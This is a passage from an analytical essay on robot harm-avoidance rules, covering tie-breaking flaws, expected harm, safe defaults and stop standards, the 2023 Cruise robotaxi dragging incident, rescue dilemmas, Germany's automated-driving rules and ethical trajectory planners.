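The NAO robots' 0.2 test has the same weakness. If the person scores 0.08 under all the options, the difference is zero and the robot carries on with its delivery. Bremner and colleagues' fixed limits work better here. If every task leaves the person within 1.5 metres of danger, their layer requests new options from its planner, even if all the tasks are equally bad. Changing "equally safe" to "safe enough" in the original rule would bring the same benefit. A robot that still found no way to help might take the same action as before, but it would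 have detected a problem and could call for help.

The condition can also fail when it ought to hold. Ties are common with whole-number scores but almost never happen with distances, because nearly anything the robot does will slightly change where a passer-by ends up. Suppose she will finish 3.02 metres from the hole if the robot carries on and 3.05 metres from it if the robot waits. She is in no danger either way, but she is not exactly equally safe. A robot that followed the rule exactly would wait, to keep her 3 centimetres farther from the hole. The 2014 robot avoided this because its potential function for rescues stayed at zero until danger was imminent, a restriction that the written rule doesn't contain.

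### When small differences count as ties

An obvious repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose three actions have harm scores for the person of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6, and the designer decides that a difference of up to 0.5 counts as a tie. The robot breaks ties by progress towards its goal, and the more harmful actions happen to make more progress. It compares them in pairs:

- 4.0 against 4.3 is a tie, so 4.3 wins on progress.
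- 4.3 against 4.6 is a tie, so 4.6 wins on progress.
- 4.6 against 4.0 is a difference of 0.6, so 4.0 wins on harm.

Each action beats one of the others and loses to the third, so there is no best action. A program that compares two actions and then compares the winner with the third will still choose one, but its choice depends on which two it compares first. If it starts with 4.0 and 4.3, it chooses 4.6. If it starts with 4.3 and 4.6, it chooses 4.0, and if it starts with 4.0 and 4.6, it chooses 4.3. The person's safety then depends on the order in which the software happens to list the actions.

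Bremner and colleagues' program compares every pair, so it would detect the problem, but it would then select no task. Their supplementary proof shows that their own comparisons can't form a cycle like this. The proof requires that if two tasks tie on a measure, any third task that beats one also beats the other. The example breaks this condition, because 4.3 and 4.6 tie, and 4.0 beats 4.6 but only ties with 4.3.

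Fixed limits have the same effect as recording every distance over 1.5 metres as exactly 1.5 metres and then comparing the numbers as usual. They meet the condition because comparing ordinary numbers can't produce a circular ranking.

The proof also assumes that no two tasks have the same value on any measure, and the team leaves removing that assumption to future work. The assumption is reasonable for walking distances, but not for scores like those in the hole table, where three actions all give the person a 10. If two tasks were equal on every measure, neither would beat the other, and the program would again select nothing.

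Another way to avoid circles is to compare every action with the least harmful one. The robot keeps all the actions within 0.5 of the lowest score and takes the one that makes the most progress. In the example, it keeps 4.0 and 4.3 and chooses 4.3. But under this rule, the robot can switch to a more harmful action when it loses an option it had already rejected. If an obstacle blocks the 4.0 action, the lowest score becomes 4.3, so the 4.6 action falls within the tolerance and the robot takes it.

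A fixed limit seems the best of these repairs, mainly because the designer has to state openly how much danger to a person is acceptable. But the robot then treats 1.6 metres and 3 metres from danger as the same. Below the limit it goes back to exact comparison, so an option that leaves the person 0.91 metres from danger beats one that leaves her 0.90 metres from it, regardless of the robot's orders or the risk to itself. Tracking noise could easily produce a difference of that size.

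### Harm that might not happen

So far each action has had one predicted outcome, but in reality the robot can't be sure that the person will fall. Suppose that bumping into her prevents the fall but always causes a harm of 4. If the robot leaves her alone, she falls with probability p, and the fall causes a harm of 10.

One approach is to compare the expected harm of each option, which is the sum of its possible outcomes' harm scores, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The expected harm is 10 × p if the robot leaves her alone and 4 if it bumps into her. The robot should therefore bump into her only if p is more than 0.4.

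Suppose 100 people are walking towards holes, each with a 40 per cent chance of falling in. If the robot leaves them all alone, 40 fall, for a total harm of 400. If it bumps into all of them, the total is also 400. At this break-even point, 60 of the 100 bumps are unnecessary.

A worst-case rule compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes. Here those are 10 for leaving her alone and 4 for bumping into her, so the robot intervenes even if the chance of a fall is one in a thousand. Such a robot would be unbearable on a busy pavement, since anyone near a kerb or staircase has some small chance of a fatal fall.

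The worst-case rule also depends heavily on which outcomes the designer lists. A person who is bumped could fall, hit her head and die. If the designer includes that possibility, the worst case is 10 for both actions. She is then "equally safe" either way, and the robot goes back to its default behaviour. Adding this one very unlikely outcome means that a robot that always intervened now never does. Expected harm is much less sensitive to such additions, because a very unlikely outcome adds very little to the total.

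Rescues can fail too. Let s be the probability that the bump prevents a fall that would otherwise have happened, and suppose that a person who is bumped and still falls suffers both harms. Intervening now has an expected harm of 4 + 10 × p × (1 − s), which is lower than 10 × p only if p × s is more than 0.4. A rescue that works half the time is worth attempting only if the chance of a fall is above 80 per cent. If it works less than 40 per cent of the time, it's never worth attempting.

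The original scale makes these calculations harder because it mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it is. Winfield and colleagues describe the scores as an estimated degree of danger, and give a score of 10 to somebody "likely to fall into a hole". If that score already accounts for the chance that the person won't fall, multiplying it by p counts that chance twice. A robot that works with probabilities needs scores that measure only severity.

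### Where could the numbers come from?

The threshold of 0.4 is the collision score divided by the fall score. If a collision scored 1, the robot would intervene whenever the chance of a fall was above 10 per cent, and if it scored 9, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. The size of the gap between the two scores makes no difference to the written rule, but when the robot acts on probabilities, the designer's choice of scores determines how often it bumps into people.

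Medicine has scales that could replace these guesses. Crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (most severe). These grades are enough for a rule that only ranks two injuries, but not for calculating expected harm, because they don't measure how much worse one injury is than another. A grade 4 injury isn't necessarily twice as bad as a grade 2.

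Calculating expected harm requires an exchange rate between injuries, such as how many bruises are as bad as one death. Health economists estimate these rates by asking people which trade-offs they would accept. By that standard the 2014 numbers look very odd, because taken literally, a 4 for a low-speed collision and a 10 for a death make five collisions as bad as two deaths. If people would instead accept 1,000 collisions to prevent one death, a collision should score 0.01, and the robot should intervene whenever the chance of a fall is above 0.1 per cent. It would then behave much like the worst-case robot and bump into nearly a thousand people for each one it saved.

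Many of those people would object, and their main complaint would probably be that a machine had frightened them, or had blocked their way in public when they knew where they were going. An injury scale would record their bruises but not these complaints. Bremner and colleagues name free will, privacy and dignity as things a robot in a home or hospital should respect, though their own robot scores only distances and times. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could simulate a person's emotions and take them into account, but their experiments didn't include this.

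It isn't obvious where distress would fit in a priority order. If it ranked below injury, it would matter only when two actions tied exactly on injury, which almost never happens with continuous scores. If it ranked above injury, the robot would let a person fall into a hole rather than upset her. The robot needs either a weight for distress, so that enough of it can outweigh a small risk of injury, or an injury threshold below which it starts to consider distress.

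The scores also depend only on the event, not on who is harmed. A collision scores 4 whether the robot hits a healthy adult, who might get a bruise, or a frail one, who might break a hip. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, saying that their filter treats an outcome as equally bad whatever the circumstances.

Some harm also comes too late for the robot to predict. The 2014 robot looked ahead 10 seconds, long enough to predict a fall but not the effects of a fracture over the following year. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss an example in which nearly all the harm is delayed: a robot, proposed by the machine ethics researchers Michael and Susan Anderson, that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot accepts her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set limit. Otherwise it keeps reminding her. Simulating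 her movements would not help predict this harm, so the robot gets its estimates from a health worker or a database. A delivery robot that meets a stranger beside a hole has no medical record to consult, so its designer would have to choose one collision score for everybody.

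## What counts as a safe default, and when does it fail?

For most of a robot's working day, nobody's safety depends on its next move, so the least-unsafe-outcome rule leaves it with its default safe actions. In the hole example these were turning left and standing still, which Winfield and colleagues counted as safe "from the robot's perspective". Engineers usually use "safe default" to mean a state in which the machine can't hurt people, which for most machines means being stopped.

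The 2014 robot needed both kinds of safety. Its consequence engine did not penalize passing close to the other robots in normal operation, because the infrared sensors and the ordinary controller already handled collisions. Its default actions were safe for bystanders only because this much simpler system was running underneath.

### Protective stops

The usual default for an industrial robot is the protective stop. The robot's safety system halts it when, for example, somebody walks through a light curtain around its work area, and saves its place in the program so that it can resume once the person has left. A person triggers an emergency stop deliberately, usually by pressing a red button. A robot can stop by cutting power to its motors immediately, by braking under power and then cutting it, or by braking and holding still with the power on.

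A protective stop needs very little prediction, because it doesn't depend on why a person came in or where she is going. Suppose an arm takes 0.5 seconds to detect somebody and come to rest, and people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. A person can cover 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 metres in that time, so the light curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach. An engineer can check this with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

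Even a robot arm bolted to the floor can do harm by stopping, since it may drop what it is carrying. In February 2025, ISO, the international standards body, replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, its main safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, describes a new "normal stop" that should halt the robot without accidentally releasing its load and is also meant to discourage operators from misusing the emergency stop.

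ISO 10218-1 excludes robots that the public can reach, such as service robots. The standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and its second edition was still a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. The new edition covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, and bases its requirements partly on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. Contact makes a safe stop harder to define. If a robot is halfway through lifting a patient out of bed, cutting its power could drop her, and holding still would leave her suspended in the air.

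### The minimal risk condition

A car that stops in traffic may be hit from behind, so an automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely may need to drive further before stopping. The stopped state it should reach is called a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates the requirement. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It doesn't require the lowest available risk.

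Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a graded set of such responses. The engineering firm Exponent describes them in an analysis that Cruise (2024) released in redacted form. If a fault threatened the car's ability to drive, the car pulled over. If the car lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places like junctions. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane. The worse the fault, the less the car drove before stopping, which seems sensible.

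The software had a separate procedure for collisions. It estimated how likely an injury was from what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it, then chose an emergency stop for the more severe cases and pulling over for some less severe ones.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

That evening, a Cruise car with nobody in it waited at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent reconstructed what followed, measuring time from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

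| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the robotaxi 6.55 metres short of where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer away, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
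| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked them only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, not with each other. After the collision, the robotaxi tracked the pedestrian only intermittently, and it finally braked because it detected something unidentified in the road ahead.

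Exponent's stopping calculation suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, although Exponent wrote that it might have hit her anyway. The robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her. Koopman also concludes that it had time to stop.

The dragging began because the collision software misjudged where she was. It located the impact using the last tracking data from before it. At that moment, most of her body was hidden from the relevant lidars (laser sensors that measure distance), which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by stopping in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane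 wrong, and it moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping.

The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software treated the uneven wheel rotation as a mechanical fault, so a default meant for a broken car ended the dragging. Koopman notes that the robotaxi might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

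The car would have responded the same way if it had identified the woman as a pedestrian, because its collision software already treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The software was wrong about where she was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that when the car began to pull over, its software did not factor in that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

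### Would comparing harms have helped?

The software never compared what would happen to the pedestrian if the car moved or stayed put. Its designers had decided in advance that the car should pull over after a side impact. That may well be reasonable when the injured person is lying next to the car, but here she was underneath it.

A consequence engine with the same wrong information would probably have made the same mistake. It would have simulated the car pulling forward with nobody underneath, scored moving and staying as equally harmful to the pedestrian, and passed control to the default branch. Comparing harms would have helped only if the engine had accounted for uncertainty about where she was.

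Suppose a car has just hit a person and lost track of her, and p is the probability that she is under the car. If dragging her has a harm score of 9, the expected harm of pulling over is 9 × p. If staying in the lane carries a 1 in 100 chance that another vehicle will run into the car, with a harm score of 6, the expected harm of staying is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Pulling over is better only if p is below 0.06 / 9, or about 1 in 150. With these numbers, pulling over would require near-certainty that she is not under the car.

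In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. According to the US vehicle safety regulator's closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the defect made cars pull over after certain collisions when they should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in their path. Cruise said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. As Cruise described it, the recall corrected how the software chose between two defaults, pulling over and staying still, and did not add a comparison of harms. Cruise has since ceased operations, so its cars will provide no further evidence of how well the fix works.

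Koopman proposes a simpler rule than calculating probabilities, which is that after a collision the car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. In practice, the car would wait for a person to look. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. It stopped with a tyre on the pedestrian's leg, and the emergency crew asked the staff to keep it still until the crew had freed her.

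Waiting also has drawbacks. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged the quick pullover. He still thinks a brief wait after a collision is worthwhile, which seems right given how little the car's software had established about the pedestrian.

### Robots that fall when they stop

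A car can stand still without power, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts the power.

A falling humanoid can do serious damage. If a robot of height L topples like a rigid pole, the top of its head hits the ground at a speed of √(3 × g × L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1.7-metre robot, this is √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A robot whose knees give way would land more slowly, but it could still land on anyone within about 1.7 metres.

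The designer could have a legged robot keep its power and stand still, or crouch into a stable position before the power goes off. Both need working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for stopping. A standing robot may also have to take a step to stay upright if somebody bumps into it, and it must first check that there isn't a child where it is about to put its foot. Standing still therefore requires some of the perception and prediction that a simple stop lets engineers avoid.

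Standards bodies have only recently started working on this problem. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reported that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots in factories. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

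The proposed remedy is ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had a committee draft under review. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. It will apply only in industrial environments, so it won't cover a humanoid that helps someone at home.

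### When is a fixed default better?

The case for a fixed default is strongest when there is little time. The 2014 consequence engine took half a second to test its list of actions, and a car at 18.6 mph travels 4.2 metres in that time. The pedestrian in San Francisco landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Faster computers shorten the delay, but braking for anything in the road will always need less calculation than simulating every alternative.

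Fixed defaults are also easier to test. An engineer can check a stop at ten speeds with three loads in 30 runs. A robot that compares outcomes may respond differently depending on the person's position, heading and speed and on the hazard's position. With two coordinates for each position, that is six numbers, and testing every combination of ten values for each would take a million runs. Simulation can cover many of these runs, but its results are only as accurate as its model of people.

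People can also learn what a robot will do by default. An emergency crew crawling under a stopped car needs it to stay stopped. If the car kept recalculating the least harmful action, it might start moving because somebody had walked around to the other side.

A default rests on a judgement its designer made before seeing the situation. Stopping is usually right, but it may be the worst choice on a railway crossing, and in the hole example it lets the person fall.

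A rule's expected harm per situation is how often it goes wrong multiplied by the average harm when it does. If a fixed default is wrong in 1 situation in 1,000, with an average harm of 10, its expected harm is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If comparing outcomes is wrong in 1 situation in 100, with an average harm of 4, its expected harm is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The default is better in this example, even though its failures are more serious on average.

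Nobody can measure how often a default will fail in unforeseen situations, and ordinary operation provides few examples. Among the reports that NHTSA reviewed, Cruise identified 1,113 that involved a conflict with a pedestrian, only five of which were collisions. A fleet can therefore drive for a long time and produce almost no evidence of how its cars behave after hitting somebody.

In the Cruise case, the response to a collision wasn't really fixed. The software chose between stopping and pulling over based on its diagnosis of the collision, and the diagnosis was wrong. The case is therefore weaker evidence against fixed defaults than it first appears, but it does show that a default depends on correctly detecting the condition that triggers it. The rule "stay put after hitting anything that might be a person" would have worked on 2 October, because the software had already detected such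 a collision.

A designer can combine the two approaches by having the robot follow a simple default unless it has good information and a comparison shows a large difference in harm. The least-unsafe-outcome rule as written requires neither condition. Any difference in the person's scores overrides the default, and the rule has no branch for a robot that doesn't know where the person is. Koopman's condition would supply that branch for cars that have just hit somebody.

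Waiting five seconds for a remote operator is reasonable for a car that has already stopped, but it wouldn't suit every robot. In the e-puck trial, only about 1.6 seconds passed between the first prediction of danger and the rescue, so the person by the hole would have fallen in during a five-second wait.

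## What should the robot do when it cannot protect everyone?

In the e-puck trials described so far, only one proxy human was in danger, and the robot rescued it every time. In a third trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second proxy. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and headed for it. The ethical robot had the same starting point and goal as before.

Winfield's Robohub post *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the robot rescued one proxy 16 times, both proxies 3 times and neither 14 times. It rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. In total, it saved 22 of the 66 proxies that headed for the hole, or one in three.

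### Why the robot dithered

The 14 complete failures are surprising because the videos showed that the robot had enough time to reach one of the proxies. It often started towards one, detected the danger to the other, and changed course. In the failed run that the paper illustrates, the robot had detected danger to both proxies by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. The consequence engine refreshed about ten times between those two points.

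The engine decided afresh every half second, with no record of which rescue the robot had begun. This had helped in the second trial, but when two rescues were equally good, the robot could reverse its decision each time.

The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same time, so in some runs the engine predicted danger to one proxy first, and the robot went to that one. After turning that proxy away, the robot faced the same situation as in the second trial, and in three runs it still had time to save the other proxy.

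Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a tie-break but decided that such a rule "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". According to Robohub, they also left it out because they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma.

Their first reason is a good one for not programming a preference between the proxies, but it is less convincing as a reason for letting the robot switch between them, since nearly everyone agrees that saving one person is better than saving nobody. The robot could have avoided favouring either proxy by tossing a coin and sticking to the result. If it had saved exactly one in every run, it would have saved 33 proxies instead of 22.

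A robot that has committed to rescuing one person should still give up if she turns away from the hole by herself, or if the robot can no longer reach her in time. Otherwise it might chase someone who is already safe while another person falls in.

The dilemma may also have looked harder than it was because each action available to the robot was to drive to a single point. The robot therefore never compared the two orders in which it could try to save both proxies. It saved both three times without such a plan, and might have done so more often if it could have planned two stops.

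### Five ways to choose

Suppose that a heavy set of shelves is toppling onto three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, and that a robot can hold it up at the left end, at the right end or in the middle. The heaviest shelves are at Cal's end. If the robot does nothing, all three people die. The harm scores for the other options are:

| Where the robot holds the shelves | Ann | Ben | Cal | People harmed | Total harm | Greatest harm |
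|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Right end | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

If the robot tries to harm the fewest people, it holds the left end, and Cal dies. This rule is easy to explain and requires little information, but it counts Ben's bruise as heavily as Cal's death. The designer could tell the robot to count only serious injuries, say those that score 5 or more. The robot would then hold the middle, where nobody is seriously hurt, so whether Cal lives depends on the cut-off.

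Dennis and colleagues' filter minimizes total harm, so the robot would choose the right end. This rule considers how badly each person is hurt, but it assumes that the scores can meaningfully be added. If Ann's injury at the right end scored 9 instead of 6, the total there would be 11, and the robot would choose the left end, letting Cal die to spare Ann and Ben nonfatal injuries.

A robot that does its best for the worst-off person compares only the greatest harm under each option, so it holds the middle, where nobody suffers anything worse than a 4. But suppose 100 more people were standing next to Cal, and each would be unhurt if the robot held the right end but would score a 4 if it held the middle. The robot would still hold the middle, injuring 100 extra people to bring Ann's score down from 6 to 4.

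The robot could also pick one of the three people at random and do whatever is best for that person. If it picks Ann or Ben, it holds the left end, and if it picks Cal, it holds the right. This gives Cal a one in three chance of escaping unhurt. But the robot never holds the middle, because that is nobody's best option, even though it is the only option that spares everyone a serious injury.

Finally, the robot could commit to protecting the first person it detects. This is the quickest method, and it is roughly what happened by accident in the successful runs of the third trial. If the robot comes in from the left, it probably detects Ann first, holds the left end, and lets Cal die. This method is less fair than a lottery because sensors detect some people more easily than others. A robot on a street would tend to help whoever was nearer, taller or better lit, so the same sorts of people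 would repeatedly go unprotected.

Neither counting people, adding up harm nor protecting the worst-off would have broken the tie in the third trial. Whichever proxy the robot saved, one would be harmed, and the total harm and the greatest harm would both be 10. Only a random draw or the order of detection could have decided which proxy to save, and the robot would also have had to remember its decision.

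### Should the numbers count?

When the groups are unequal, many people think it is obvious that the robot should save the larger one. The philosopher John Taurek disagreed in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). He imagined having just enough of a drug to save either one man, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Taurek said he would toss a coin, which would give each of the six an equal chance of living.

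Taurek argued that a death is a loss to the person who dies, and that nobody suffers five deaths. If each of the five would lose only what David would lose, then no single person would lose more from the five deaths than David would from his own. Taurek also asked what David should do if he owned the drug. Most people would let him take it. Taurek thought this counted against the idea that five deaths are simply a worse outcome than one, and that everybody therefore has a reason to prevent the five instead.

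A well-known reply in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) develops an idea of Frances Kamm's. It begins with one person on each side, whose claims are equal, and then adds a second person to one side. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that her life has counted for nothing, because her presence has made no difference to what the rescuer does. The rescuer should therefore let the newcomer's claim break the tie. The argument is meant to show that numbers matter without adding one person's loss to another's. Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that it doesn't quite show this, because the newcomer's claim breaks the tie only if the rescuer considers it together with the claim of the person beside her.

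Jens Timmermann proposed a compromise in 2004. The rescuer draws one of the six names and saves that person, along with anyone who can be saved at the same time. David then has a one in six chance, and the other five survive if the draw picks any of them. On average, 3 people die with the coin, about 1.7 with the draw, and 1 if the rescuer always saves the five.

Unlike Taurek's rescuer, a robot's designer writes one rule for many future emergencies, before anybody knows who will be in them. This gives the designer a reason to consider how many people each rule would save. Somebody who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with the coin, 72 per cent with the draw and 83 per cent if the robot always saves the larger group. That person would have good reason to agree to the last rule in advance. The argument is weaker if some people can expect to be in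 the smaller group repeatedly, as people who usually travel alone might.

### The German rules for cars

Germany had to take a position on these questions before it could license driverless cars. In 2016, its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. Its report contains 20 rules. The commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas, for example by limiting where a car can drive. Rules 7 to 9 deal with the dilemmas that remain.

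Under Rule 7, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority" when harm is unavoidable. The car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. This is the easy case, since few people would want a car to hit a cyclist to spare a parked van.

In Rule 8, the commission states that a choice between one human life and another cannot be "clearly standardized", or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. Its reasoning is partly legal. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may consider the circumstances and decide that the driver was not culpable. A programmer has to make the choice years earlier, without knowing the circumstances.

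Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It adds that "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another", but the next sentence says that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if a car can hit either one person or two, a program that reduces the number of injuries steers towards the one.

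In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview on the Technical University of Munich's website, commission member Christoph Lütge defends the distinction. The interviewer points out that Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even to save more people. Lütge answers that the authorities can identify the people on the plane, whereas a general program for cars reduces casualties without anyone knowing who the victims will be.

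This helps, but not as much as Lütge suggests. The law the court struck down was also general, since parliament passed it without knowing who would be on the plane. By the time a car's program runs, the people it harms are as real as the plane's passengers. A better defence may be that societies already accept some such general rules. The criteria for allocating donor organs, for instance, determine in advance which patients will get one and which may die waiting.

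Germany put part of this into law in 2021, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the act as giving the country a worldwide lead. The text of section 1e appears in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill to amend the Road Traffic Act. It requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

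- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car must damage one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance, and human life has "die höchste Priorität" (the highest priority).
- If the car must endanger one human life or another, it applies "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics).

Section 1e doesn't mention the number of people at risk. It includes neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor its tolerance of programs that reduce injuries. The number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, so the wording seems to allow cars to be programmed to take numbers into account, but doesn't require it. The German government said in its official reasons that it preferred an abstract rule because no list of specific dilemmas could be complete. The rule also had to fit the constitution's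 guarantees of human dignity and the right to life.

The ban on using personal characteristics stops a car from sacrificing an old man because he has fewer years left, but it also stops the car from protecting him because his bones break more easily. Designers therefore can't include age or frailty in harm scores, even though both are among the best predictors of how badly a particular person would be hurt.

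### Sharing out risk before a crash

Cars rarely have to choose between certain deaths, but they constantly make choices that affect people's risks. A car that leaves more room when it passes a cyclist reduces her risk but increases an oncoming driver's. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), a set of recommendations for the European Commission, therefore treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk.

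Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into software. At each time step, their planner does the following:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
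3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. It drives the cheapest path until the next time step, then starts again.

As long as valid paths exist, the planner scores them on a combination of risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If there are none, it considers only risk. The least-unsafe-outcome rule also has two branches, but this planner switches to its second branch only when no path is safe enough.

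Risk here means the expected harm of a collision, R = p × H, with the harm H on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (speed of A relative to B)

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500 / 1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 metres per second, and the car's by about 0.5. A formula based on US crash data converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The formula does not account for age or gender. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave open whether death is worse than a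 lifelong disability, so the formula does not rank them.

A path carries a risk at every moment, and the planner uses the highest of these for each road user. It then works out the risk part of the cost from four terms:

- the average risk to all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which penalises inequality
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, which gives priority to the worst-off
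- a deduction for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally

Together with the maximum acceptable risk, these make up the planner's five ethical principles. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, but adding principles together can give odd results. Suppose one path exposes the car's passenger to a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a cyclist to 4 in 1,000. Another exposes both to 4 in 1,000. The greatest possible harm is the same on each path. In thousandths, the first path has an average risk of 2.5 and a difference of 3, for a total of 5.5. The second has an average of 4 and no difference, for a total of 4. With equal weights, the planner takes the second path because its total is lower, even though this quadruples the passenger's risk without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down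 objection to equality. A small enough weight on inequality would avoid it here.

A more serious problem, at least in the formulas as printed, is that the planner divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction for responsibility. With ten road users, each person's risk adds a tenth of its value to the cost. If the planner assigns a pedestrian 30 per cent of the responsibility, it subtracts three tenths of her risk. Counting only these two terms, the cost falls as her risk rises, so the car would have a reason to endanger her. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to rule this out, and dividing the deduction by the number of road users would do so. They also concede that software can't always judge responsibility, since a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing for her life.

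Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They gave all the principles equal weight except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. When they compared the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The results for crashes were less clear. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes.

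### Risk from other people's perspectives

The planner estimates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the same manoeuvre can be riskier from another person's point of view. For example, an automated car might overtake through another driver's blind spot and move in ahead of him. The car's sensors have tracked him throughout and show that there is enough room. He hasn't seen the car and can't predict what it will do, so he may brake or swerve.

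They also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems wrong, because that planner's harm formula gives the pedestrian and the car very different changes in speed. Their point about uncertainty is fair, though, since the earlier planner doesn't estimate how well other people can predict the car.

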